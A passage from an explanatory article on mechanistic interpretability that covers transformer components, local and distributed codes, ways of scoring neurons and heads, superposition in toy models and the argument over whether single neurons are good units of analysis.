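# Distributed Representation and Component-Level Interpretability of Neural Networks

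## Neurons, heads, features and how behaviour is traced to a part

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Researchers in this field often attribute a behaviour to a particular part of the network. For example, if a language model completes the sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "wrong", a researcher might ask which part of the model produced that word. The answer might be one neuron, a few attention heads, or a pattern spread across a large number of neurons. Researchers disagree about which of these is most common and whether their usual methods could distinguish them.

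### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps of layer $\ell$ as

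$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. Because every step is an addition, the vector after the last layer $L$ is a plain sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the blocks:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( \text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k) \right).$$

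A final matrix, the unembedding, converts $h_L$ into one raw score, or logit, for each possible next token. These formulas leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector. Barez and colleagues treat it as little more than a common scaling factor when the input is fixed.

Attention blocks move information between token positions. Each block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every pair of positions, then adds to each position a weighted mix of vectors from the others. Its output is $W_O V A^\top$, where $A$ holds the weights, $V$ holds the residual vectors after projection into a smaller space, and $W_O$ maps the result back to full size. In the example sentence, the model has to predict the verdict at the last token, "morally", so some head must carry information there from "Stealing".

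An MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately:

$$a = \sigma(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \text{MLP}(h) = W_2\, a + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the residual vector into a much longer one. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately; the original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. $W_2$, called the down-projection, maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. Each neuron is one entry of $a$, and its whole contribution to the residual stream is its activation $a_i$ times the $i$-th column of $W_2$.

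Some papers also count the entries of the MLP's output, after the down-projection, as neurons, but these are different from the entries of $a$. Since $\sigma$ acts on each entry of $a$ separately, the axes of that space have a computational meaning, and researchers call them a privileged basis. The axes of the residual stream are not special in this way, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the neighbouring matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour. A single entry of the output is therefore a more or less arbitrary coordinate. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) base much of their case for neurons on this point, since earlier comparisons had used the outputs.

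### Components, features and directions

A component is a part that the architecture provides, usually one neuron or one attention head. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and may use, such as "describes a theft". A direction is a vector $\phi$ in activation space. If a feature is represented along $\phi$, the dot product $\phi^\top h$ gives its strength in the activation vector $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ raises or lowers that strength. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test for features, requiring that changing a feature's activation also changes the behaviour that goes with the concept.

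A neuron corresponds to the direction along its own axis, but features need not lie along such axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this mismatch can mislead, using an example of two neurons that each carry one feature. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, one feature lies along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other along $(-1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both neurons now respond to both features, so anyone who inspected them one at a time would call them polysemantic. The two directions are still at right angles, however, and rotating back recovers the original code. Polysemantic neurons therefore show that features and axes are not aligned, but they do not by themselves establish superposition, which is the storage of more features than there are dimensions.

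### Local and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the definitions the field still uses. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. Four units, each either on (1) or off (0), are enough to compare the two.

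| Item | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1000 | 1100 |
| horse | 0100 | 1010 |
| piano | 0010 | 1001 |
| apple | 0001 | 0110 |
| lorry | no unit left | 0101 |
| river | no unit left | 0011 |

In the local code the third unit means "piano", so a researcher who finds it active knows what the network represents. In the distributed code the first unit is active for cat, horse and piano, which have nothing obvious in common. Its activity narrows the possibilities to those three items, and only the second unit distinguishes cat from the other two. Hinton and colleagues described each unit as standing for a set of items, with the active units together encoding the item that lies in all their sets.

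If the third unit fails, the local code loses the piano completely, whereas in the distributed code horse, apple and river each lose half of their pattern but all six patterns remain distinct. However, the distributed code becomes ambiguous when several items are present together. Cat and river together switch on all four units, and so do horse and lorry. Hinton and colleagues concluded that a code with such broadly tuned units works only if few of the things it encodes are present at once.

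They also showed why a network might use one anyway. Suppose $n$ units encode the position of a point in $k$-dimensional space, and each unit responds to any point within a radius $r$ of its centre. The accuracy of the code is then proportional to $n r^{k-1}$. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times more accurate, even though each unit on its own locates the point less precisely.

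### The argument in the 1980s

Hinton and colleagues describe an early ablation experiment in their chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two-volume work by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) and their research group. A small network with 30 input units for letters, 20 intermediate units, and 30 output units for elements of meaning learned arbitrary meanings for 20 words. Each word involved many intermediate units, which were in turn shared among many words. After long training, the network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Hinton and colleagues then removed one intermediate unit at a time. This typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, and no word was lost entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

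Scoring those 20 units one by one would have shown that none of them mattered much, although together they carried all the information from spelling to meaning. This is the simplest form of the worry about component-level explanation. Retraining also suggested that the representation was distributed. Hinton and colleagues added noise to the connections, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network with a few words left out. Performance on the omitted words also improved substantially, which would not have happened if each word had a separate unit.

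A network can use distributed representations and still have specialised regions. Hinton and colleagues expected different modules for different kinds of content, with a distributed code inside each, and described such representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Evidence that one layer or block matters for a behaviour is therefore compatible with either a local or a distributed code inside it.

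In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) rejected what he called the conceptual unit hypothesis, that single units mean roughly what words mean. He held that a concept is a complex pattern over many units, and that each unit participates in many such patterns. A single unit may still have a meaning, but a much finer one than a word's. In a model of English past tenses that he discussed, the verb "go" was a large pattern over phonetic features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". He inferred that an account in everyday concepts will generally be incomplete, informal or imprecise, and that a complete and exact account exists only at the level of the units. If he is right, a sentence such as "this neuron detects wrongdoing" can be a useful approximation.

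Neuroscientists had a parallel dispute about the brain. The standard example is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only when a person recognises their grandmother. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, described the traditional proposals as two extremes: one neuron per concept and a fully distributed, "holographic" code. The question stayed open long afterwards. In a later collection of ten articles edited by Roy and others, four argue that single cells or exclusive groups of cells encode abstract concepts, and three argue for a sparse distributed code.

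### Four ways to score a component

A researcher who wants to trace the verdict to a part needs a number that stands for the verdict. The usual choice is a difference of logits, here

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{"wrong"}) - \text{logit}(\text{"acceptable"}).$$

Most methods also need a second input $x'$ that differs from the original $x$ only in the property being studied, for instance "Buying medicine for a dying child is morally". Arora and colleagues used a standard set of such pairs for grammar, in which "The parents" should be followed by "are" and "The parent" by "is". In the formulas below, $v(x)$ is the activation of component $v$ on input $x$, and $\text{do}(v=c)$ means that the researcher sets $v$ to $c$ and recomputes everything after it.

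**Ablation** replaces the activation with a fixed value $c$, usually zero or the component's average over a dataset, and measures the loss:

$$\text{Abl}(v) = m(x) - m(x;\ \text{do}(v = c)).$$

Zero is the simpler choice, but the component may seldom take that value in normal operation, in which case the later layers receive a kind of input that did not occur in training.

**Activation patching** uses the component's own activation from the other run as the replacement:

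$$\text{Patch}(v) = m(x) - m(x;\ \text{do}(v = v(x'))).$$

Everything the two sentences share stays the same, so the score isolates the component's contribution to the difference between them. Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, from $x$ into $x'$, to see how much of the model's output on $x$ one component can restore.

**Direct logit attribution** requires no intervention. Since the final residual vector is a sum, the verdict score is a sum too:

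$$m(x) = \frac{1}{s} \sum_c u^\top o_c(x).$$

Here $o_c$ is what component $c$ added to the residual stream at the last token, $u$ is the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two answers, and $s$ is the scale that layer normalisation applied on this input. The term for $c$ is its direct contribution. Any effect $c$ has by changing the input of later components is counted in the terms for those components.

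**Gradient attribution** estimates the result of patching without carrying it out. It multiplies the change in activation by the slope of the score:

$$\text{Grad}(v) = \left( v(x) - v(x') \right) \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

Patching needs a separate run of the model for each component. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes slopes during training, is enough to estimate the effect of patching every component. The estimate is exact when the score depends linearly on the activation, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Integrated Gradients, a refinement that Arora and colleagues tested, averages the slope over several points between $v(x')$ and $v(x)$.

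### A worked case

An invented model shows how far the four scores can differ. An early layer has three neurons, of which $n_1$ and $n_3$ respond to theft and $n_2$ responds to medicine. A neuron in a later layer computes $g = \max(0,\ n_1 + n_2 - 2)$. The verdict score is $m = 2g + n_3 - 1$.

On the "Stealing" sentence the early activations are 3, 1 and 1, so $g = 2$ and $m = 4$. On the "Buying" sentence they are 0, 1 and 0, so $g = 0$ and $m = -1$. The gap to explain is 5 points. To patch $n_1$, the researcher runs the "Stealing" sentence with $n_1$ set to 0, its value on the "Buying" sentence. The later neuron then receives $0 + 1 - 2 = -1$ and outputs zero, and the score becomes $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$. It has fallen by 4 points, which is the patching effect of $n_1$. The same procedure for the other units, and the other three methods, give these results:

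| Neuron | "Stealing" | "Buying" | Loss when set to zero | Loss when patched | Gradient estimate | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n_1$ | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| $n_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $n_3$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $g$ | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Ablating the medicine neuron $n_2$ changes the score, but patching it does not. Both results are correct, because the score depends on $n_2$, but $n_2$ has the same activation in both sentences and so cannot account for the difference between them. Ablating $n_2$ by replacing its activation with the average over the two sentences would also have no effect, so the result of ablation depends on the replacement value. The theft neuron $n_1$ makes no direct contribution because it affects the score only through $g$.

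The gradient estimate for $n_1$ is too high. On the "Stealing" sentence the slope is 2, so a change of 3 gives an estimate of 6, but the later neuron goes silent once $n_1$ falls below 1. Averaging the slope over the whole path corrects the error. The slope is 0 for the third of the path where the later neuron is silent and 2 for the rest, so the average is 4/3 and the estimate is 4.

The scores are also not shares of the verdict. The patching losses in the table add up to 9 points, even though the gap is 5, because $n_1$ and $g$ lie on the same pathway and each receives credit for the same 4 points.

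### Reading, computing and depending

Claims that a feature is "in" some part of a model can mean three things, and writers often run them together.

They can mean that the feature is readable there. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the feature from the activations. In the invented model, a probe could distinguish theft from purchase using $n_1$, $n_3$ or $g$. In a real transformer, it could probably do so using the vector for "Stealing" before the first layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether anything later in the model uses it.

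They can mean that the part computes the feature: its output explicitly represents something that its inputs did not. In the invented model, $g$ combines theft with medicine, a conjunction that no earlier neuron represents. A head that copies "theft" from one position to another computes nothing new in this sense, though the model may need it to reach the verdict.

They can also mean that the output depends on the part, which ablation and patching measure. The output can depend on a part that doesn't represent the feature at all, as it does when the medicine neuron is ablated. A feature can also be perfectly readable from a part without affecting the output, if later layers don't use it.

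Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer scale of six levels. At the first level, a feature is statistically present in the activations. At the second, a decoder of a stated kind can read it accurately. At the third, researchers have recovered its actual direction. At the fourth, a reconstruction built from the recovered features can replace the activations without changing the model's behaviour. The fifth level requires that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth requires that the account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Evidence at one level does not automatically support a claim at another. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this does not show that the direction is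 the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

Researchers disagree most sharply about which unit to study. Those who follow Hinton and Smolensky hold that features are spread over so many components that a short list of neurons or heads will miss most of the mechanism. Arora and colleagues answer that neurons, taken before the down-projection, give explanations as compact as those built from learned features. In a large body of work, researchers replace components with circuits of learned features, which an auxiliary network such as a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations. Other researchers treat directions, or subspaces of a few dimensions, as the proper units, regardless of which components produce them. Some focus on the weights, either splitting a trained network's weights into simpler pieces or training networks with so few connections that their parts are easier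 to interpret.

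## The case that features are spread over many components

A language model has to represent an enormous range of properties, from grammatical number to kinds of wrongdoing, with a limited number of neurons in each layer. Any passage of text involves only a few of these properties, so a network can store features along directions that overlap a little, and so fit many more of them. These directions will often run across many neurons, so a researcher who scores neurons one at a time would see only a small part of each feature.

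### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to test this idea exactly. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ artificial features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

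$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature $i$, and $h$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Taking the dot product of $h$ with $W_i$ reads the feature back:

$$W_i \cdot h = \|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j.$$

The second term is interference, the amount that other active features add to the reading. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but an $m$-dimensional space can contain at most $m$ such directions.

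Training penalises the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance $I_i$. For a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i \left(1 - \|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j (W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum falls when the network represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. In this linear network, representing an extra feature never reduces the loss by more than the resulting interference increases it, so training keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. A ReLU makes interference less harmful. If only feature $i$ is active, with value 1, it causes an error of $\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$ in the reading of an inactive feature $j$. This error is zero when the overlap is negative, and a small negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap. Most of the remaining errors occur when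 several features are active at once, which rarely happens if the features are sparse.

Elhage and colleagues trained such a network on five features with two hidden dimensions. When the features were dense, it represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

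Two dimensions leave little room for directions that are almost at right angles, but real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of $d(d-m)/m$ for the total squared overlap between $d$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions. At this bound, if the overlap is evenly distributed and $d$ is much larger than $m$, a typical pair has a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in size, which is less than 0.02 in 4,096 dimensions.

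### Whether the features can be recovered

Overlapping directions are useful only if the features can be separated again, so Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition with two conditions, taken from Prieto and colleagues (2026). The direction of each feature in the set must overlap that of at least one other, and a single decoder (any rule that maps $h$ back to the feature values) must recover every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance.

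The choice of decoder matters a great deal, as their smallest example shows. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, share a single dimension: $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU decoder reads the first as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. Both readings are correct unless both features are active, in which case $h$ is zero and the decoder misses both. This happens with probability $p^2$. The share of each feature's variance that the decoder accounts for is then

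$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is 0.89 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, and it approaches 1 as the features become sparser. A linear decoder cannot exceed 1/2 at any sparsity, because half the variance of $h$ comes from the other feature and no linear rule can separate the two. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network stores almost perfectly.

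Larger codes show a similar gap. Shi and colleagues report that when up to $k$ features are active at once, a single linear map needs a width that grows roughly with $k^2$ to recover all of them on every input. A decoder that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with $h$ needs a width that grows roughly with $k$, provided the directions meet certain conditions.

### Five features in two neurons

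The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Here the two hidden numbers stand for two neurons, though unlike ReLU neurons they can be negative. The five features have length 1 and point at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The readings below are dot products, before the bias and the final ReLU.

| Feature | Weight on neuron 1 | Weight on neuron 2 | Reading when only feature 1 is active | Loss without neuron 1 | Loss without neuron 2 |
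|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0°) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 (72°) | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 (144°) | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 (216°) | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 (288°) | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | 10% | 90% |

When only feature 1 is active, features 3 and 4 have negative readings, which the ReLU removes. Features 2 and 5 have false readings of 0.31, which a negative bias can remove, though it also shrinks the true reading. In the trained networks, slightly longer directions compensated for the shrinkage.

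The last two columns show the effect of ablation. If feature 3 is active alone with value 1, the neurons take the values −0.81 and 0.59. Its reading is $(-0.81)^2 + 0.59^2 = 0.65 + 0.35 = 1$. Setting neuron 1 to zero leaves 0.35, a loss of 65%. The same ablation removes all of feature 1's reading and about 10% of feature 2's. In general, ablating a neuron removes a share of each feature's reading equal to the square of the feature's weight on that neuron, and each feature's shares add up to 100% across the neurons.

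A researcher who tested only feature 1 would correctly conclude that it depends entirely on neuron 1, but might not notice that removing this neuron also damages the other four features. No single neuron accounts for feature 3. These results also depend on the pentagon's orientation. Rotating all five directions by 45 degrees divides feature 1 equally between the two neurons but leaves every overlap unchanged. The toy network behaves identically in either orientation, so its training favours neither.

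The code fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active at value 1, the five readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50 and −0.50. Feature 2 has the highest reading even though it is absent. A similar confusion occurred in the four-unit code, where cat and river together looked like horse and lorry. Two or more features are active on about 8% of inputs if each feature is active 10% of the time, but on only about 0.1% of inputs if each is active 1% of the time.

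Training can also arrange feature directions so that their overlaps do less harm. Elhage and colleagues gave a network with 10 hidden dimensions two groups of 10 features, where the features in each group always occurred together. The network placed the directions within each group almost at right angles, so nearly all the overlap was between groups. If language models do the same, a study using only one kind of text may find little interference even in a model with heavy superposition.

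### One feature over a hundred neurons

With more neurons, a feature can be spread much more thinly. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons. Its direction has length 1, since $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$, so its reading is as strong as if the feature had its own neuron. Removing any one neuron lowers the reading by 1%. A researcher who counts a neuron as relevant only if removing it lowers the reading by at least 5% will find no relevant neurons, even though the 100 neurons together account for the whole reading.

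An uneven spread can be more misleading. Suppose one neuron carries 20% of the feature and the other 99 share the remaining 80%, or about 0.8% each. Only the first neuron passes the 5% threshold. Its activity rises and falls with the feature and removing it has a measurable effect, so a researcher could reasonably call it the neuron for that feature, although 80% of the feature lies in other neurons. Because the shares add up to 100%, at most 20 neurons can pass a 5% threshold, however many carry the feature. This arithmetic assumes that later layers read the feature linearly. In a real network, the effects of removing parts may not add up this way.

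Features in superposition can share neurons and still involve only a few each. Elhage and colleagues found this when they also put a ReLU on the hidden layer, which gives the neurons a privileged basis. They trained this network on 10 features with five neurons. When each feature was active at least half the time, every feature that the network represented had its own neuron. As the features became sparser, more of the neurons became polysemantic. When each feature was active at most 4% of the time, each one corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each neuron helped represent four features. A 5% threshold would easily detect both neurons in a pair, but naming only one would leave out much of the feature.

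The amount of superposition may also depend on the architecture. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, which send each input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) extended the toy model to this design. With six hidden dimensions in total, an ordinary network represented 10 of 20 features, while a network with three two-dimensional experts represented eight. Features in different experts did not interfere. In a larger comparison, the number of features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose, though the ordinary network still restored its input more accurately. If large models behave the same way, the case for the distributed view is somewhat weaker for mixtures of experts.

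### Other reasons why a neuron responds to several things

Rotation can also make neurons polysemantic without superposition, as the code rotated by 45 degrees showed. It is just as troublesome for someone scoring single neurons, because removing either neuron in that code halves the reading of every feature. A change of axes undoes a rotation and gives each feature its own coordinate, but it cannot do this for superposition, where there are more features than axes. For superposition, researchers need a larger set of directions.

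A third possibility is incidental polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights can still push several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there. In this case a feature may depend mostly on one neuron, so attributing it to that neuron would be largely correct, but it would be wrong to assume that the neuron does nothing else.

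*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) offers a rival account, in which a neuron's combination of responses has a purpose. A neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may be computing a relation between them, such as "fashionable", whereas a superposition account would treat them as two unrelated features that happen to share a neuron. If it is computing a relation, the single neuron could be the right unit of analysis, and splitting its response into parts would be a mistake.

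Claflin tested this on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. He first trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the layer's activations from learned features. He then trained a second network to predict the remaining error from those features, using both a weighted sum and products of pairs. This reduced the error by about 23%, but the products made up only 4.5% of the correction. The weighted sum made up the rest, and Claflin suggests that a much larger autoencoder might learn that part. He also changed one unit derived from the products, which he had selected for its sensitivity to formality and emotion. The effects on formal and emotional words did not simply add up ($p = 0.027$). These results suggest that some information lies in combinations of features, but they do not show what polysemantic neurons compute, because Claflin reconstructed a whole layer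 and did not test individual neurons. A conjunction is also compatible with superposition, since many neurons can jointly compute the same combination of two features.

### Spread across heads and layers

Attention heads can share a feature, as neurons can, because their outputs are summed. Suppose eight heads all carry "theft" from "Stealing" to "morally" in the earlier example and contribute equally to the result. Removing any one of them weakens the feature by 12.5%. A single head can also carry several features at once, since it copies whatever its projections let through. There is less evidence from trained models for heads than for neurons. Shi and colleagues note that most earlier analyses took the head as their unit. They point to a method by Bushnaq and colleagues (2026), tested on a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters, which splits the weights into pieces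 that can span several heads. Researchers can use it to find computations that heads share, but it does not show how common these are.

The residual stream allows the same kind of sharing between layers. If three successive MLP blocks add 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 of a feature along the same direction, the stream contains the whole feature after the third block, but no single block produced more than 40% of it. This possibility is called cross-layer superposition, and it is one reason *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) studied the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet instead of its MLP layers. In principle, the stream contains the accumulated sum and not just one layer's part.

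A direction that one layer writes into the residual stream remains there until a later layer cancels it, so a feature can appear in many layers without those layers having built it together. Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained a single set of learned features across all the layers of an 18-layer model. Shi and colleagues report that many of these features were strong in most layers, and that some changed direction gradually from one layer to the next. Lindsey and colleagues considered this consistent with either cross-layer superposition or features that form early and are amplified later. Ablating the early layer would remove most of a feature that formed there, but only part of a feature in cross-layer superposition.

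### Storing a feature and computing one

Besides storing features, a network has to compute new ones from them. Elhage and colleagues tested this with the absolute value function, which two neurons can compute as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. They trained networks to compute it for many sparse features at once, with fewer neurons than features, and found that several neurons jointly computed each output and were shared between outputs. Sometimes one neuron activated an unrelated output as a side effect, another inhibited that output in those cases, and the final ReLU removed the negative remainder. They suggested that real networks might be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks".

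Shi and colleagues also describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that makes the sharing explicit. The network computes the conjunction of every pair of features. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it is active only when at least two of its inputs are. To read the conjunction of theft and medicine, one averages the neurons that connect to both.

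For example, a network might have 1,000 input features and 10,000 neurons, with each neuron connected to a random tenth of the inputs. About 100 neurons then connect to both theft and medicine. If only those two features are active, each of the 100 neurons outputs $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so their average is 1. If theft and "child" are active but medicine is not, only about 10 of the 100 neurons also connect to "child", and the average is about 0.1. These errors grow as more inputs become active, so the method again depends on sparsity. The 10,000 neurons together compute nearly 500,000 conjunctions, and each neuron takes part in about 5,000 of them. Removing one of the 100 neurons lowers the reading for theft and medicine from 1 to 0.99. A network can therefore spread computation thinly over many neurons, as it can storage in the earlier example.

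Computation is much more expensive than storage, however. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues review, compared the two for yes-or-no features, with a fixed limit on how many are active at once. Storing $d'$ such features takes a number of dimensions proportional to $\log d'$, so capacity grows exponentially with width. For computation, they considered a network design that can produce any ordered list of $d'$ conjunctions, depending on its weights. This requires at least on the order of $d' \log d'$ bits of parameters. If the network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, its width $m$ must satisfy

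$$m = \Omega\left(\sqrt{d' \log d'}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". They also gave a construction with a width of about $\sqrt{d'} \log d'$, close to this limit, for inputs with at most two active features. A layer of width $m$ can therefore compute at most about $m^2 / \log m$ such features. For 1,000 neurons this is on the order of 100,000, leaving constants aside. That is far fewer than the layer could store, but still about 100 for each neuron. The limit applies to a design that must cover the whole family of tasks, and a network for one particular task may need less.

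Neither construction shows that training would find such a solution. Shi and colleagues recount studies on this question. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and they took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the set-up mixed the features together in the training target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

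Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task with an unmixed target. When training penalised the squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. When it penalised the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors much more weight, the network spread the work over all the features. Each feature still used only five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. To check this, they moved the activity pattern of one feature onto the neurons of another, and the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. Training can therefore produce shared computation, but in this task it depended on the loss function.

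### Evidence from trained language models

Most of the exact results above come from networks whose features the researchers chose themselves. Gorton and Lewis point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that researchers can measure superposition exactly in a toy model but not in a real one, because they would need to know the features the real model has learned. Elhage and colleagues also cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

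Templeton and colleagues assumed superposition and trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million learned features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. This is consistent with many sparse features sharing a smaller space, but it does not measure how many features the model has. The researchers chose the number of features in each autoencoder, about 65% of those in the largest one were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and Anthropic has not published the width of the layer.

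The unembedding offers a more direct test because the tokens serve as a list of candidate features. In a toy model with strong superposition, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted that the loss should fall in proportion to $1/m$ as the width $m$ grows. Shi and colleagues report that Liu's group fitted the same relation to open language models and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Liu's group also examined the overlaps between token directions in the unembedding, but did not measure the intermediate layers, where researchers most want to know what neurons do.

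The most relevant evidence on neurons comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2023), as Shi and colleagues describe it. Gurnee's team looked for more than 100 properties of text in Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. For each property, they trained probes that could use only a limited number of neurons, then reduced that number to see how few were enough. In the middle layers, single neurons could detect some properties, such as whether a text was in French. Ablating a French-text neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model may spread the feature over more neurons, or its other parts may compensate for the missing neuron.

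Gurnee and colleagues looked in the early layers for neurons that respond to particular compound words. They found neurons that distinguished a compound from other word pairs containing one of its parts, but these neurons also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, no single neuron was a reliable detector, but the sum of three of these neurons separated it almost perfectly from all the other combinations they observed. This is the pattern of a distributed code, as Hinton and colleagues described it. Gurnee and colleagues interpreted it as superposition, although they did not try to show that the layer holds more features than neurons, and the neurons could instead be detecting combinations of finer features.

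## The case that single neurons and heads are still good units

The toy networks show that a network can spread a feature over many neurons, but not that trained language models usually do so. Some researchers think the field gave up on neurons too early. They argue that neurons are the parts a model computes with, and cite experiments in which a small set of neurons accounts for nearly all of a behaviour.

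The idea that single units have readable meanings is older than the transformer. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found one unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. When they fixed its value, the network wrote praise or complaints to match. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues (2017) matched the units of image classifiers to concepts that people had labelled in pictures. When they rotated a layer's axes at random, the layer kept the same information, but far fewer of the new axes matched a concept.

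### Why the neuron axes are special

The rotation result suggests that a network's own axes have some special status. In a language model, this status comes from the form of the MLP block. Llama 3.1, the main model that Arora and colleagues studied, has a gated version:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\right), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z).$$

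The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, so each neuron's activation is the product of a gate value and a second value, and can be positive or negative.

Both the SiLU and the product act on one entry at a time, which makes the neuron axes a privileged basis. This is easiest to check with a ReLU, which turns the inputs (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs counterclockwise by 45 degrees, applying the ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. The choice of axes therefore affects what the layer computes, which can encourage features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. In the toy network with a ReLU on its hidden layer, very sparse features each occupied a pair of neurons.

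Neurons also have a practical advantage over learned features. A sparse autoencoder only approximates a model's activations, leaving an error term that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues note that a neuron circuit has no such term, because the neurons are the activations. Researchers can also trace neurons at any stage of training without fitting a new autoencoder each time. However, a set of neurons can reproduce a behaviour perfectly and still be hard to interpret.

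### How to test a circuit of neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with learned features on four templates for subject-verb agreement. In the harder templates, other words separate the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They treated each neuron or learned feature at each token position as a separate node, so a neuron that matters at two positions counts twice. For each template, they ranked the nodes on 300 sentence pairs, kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

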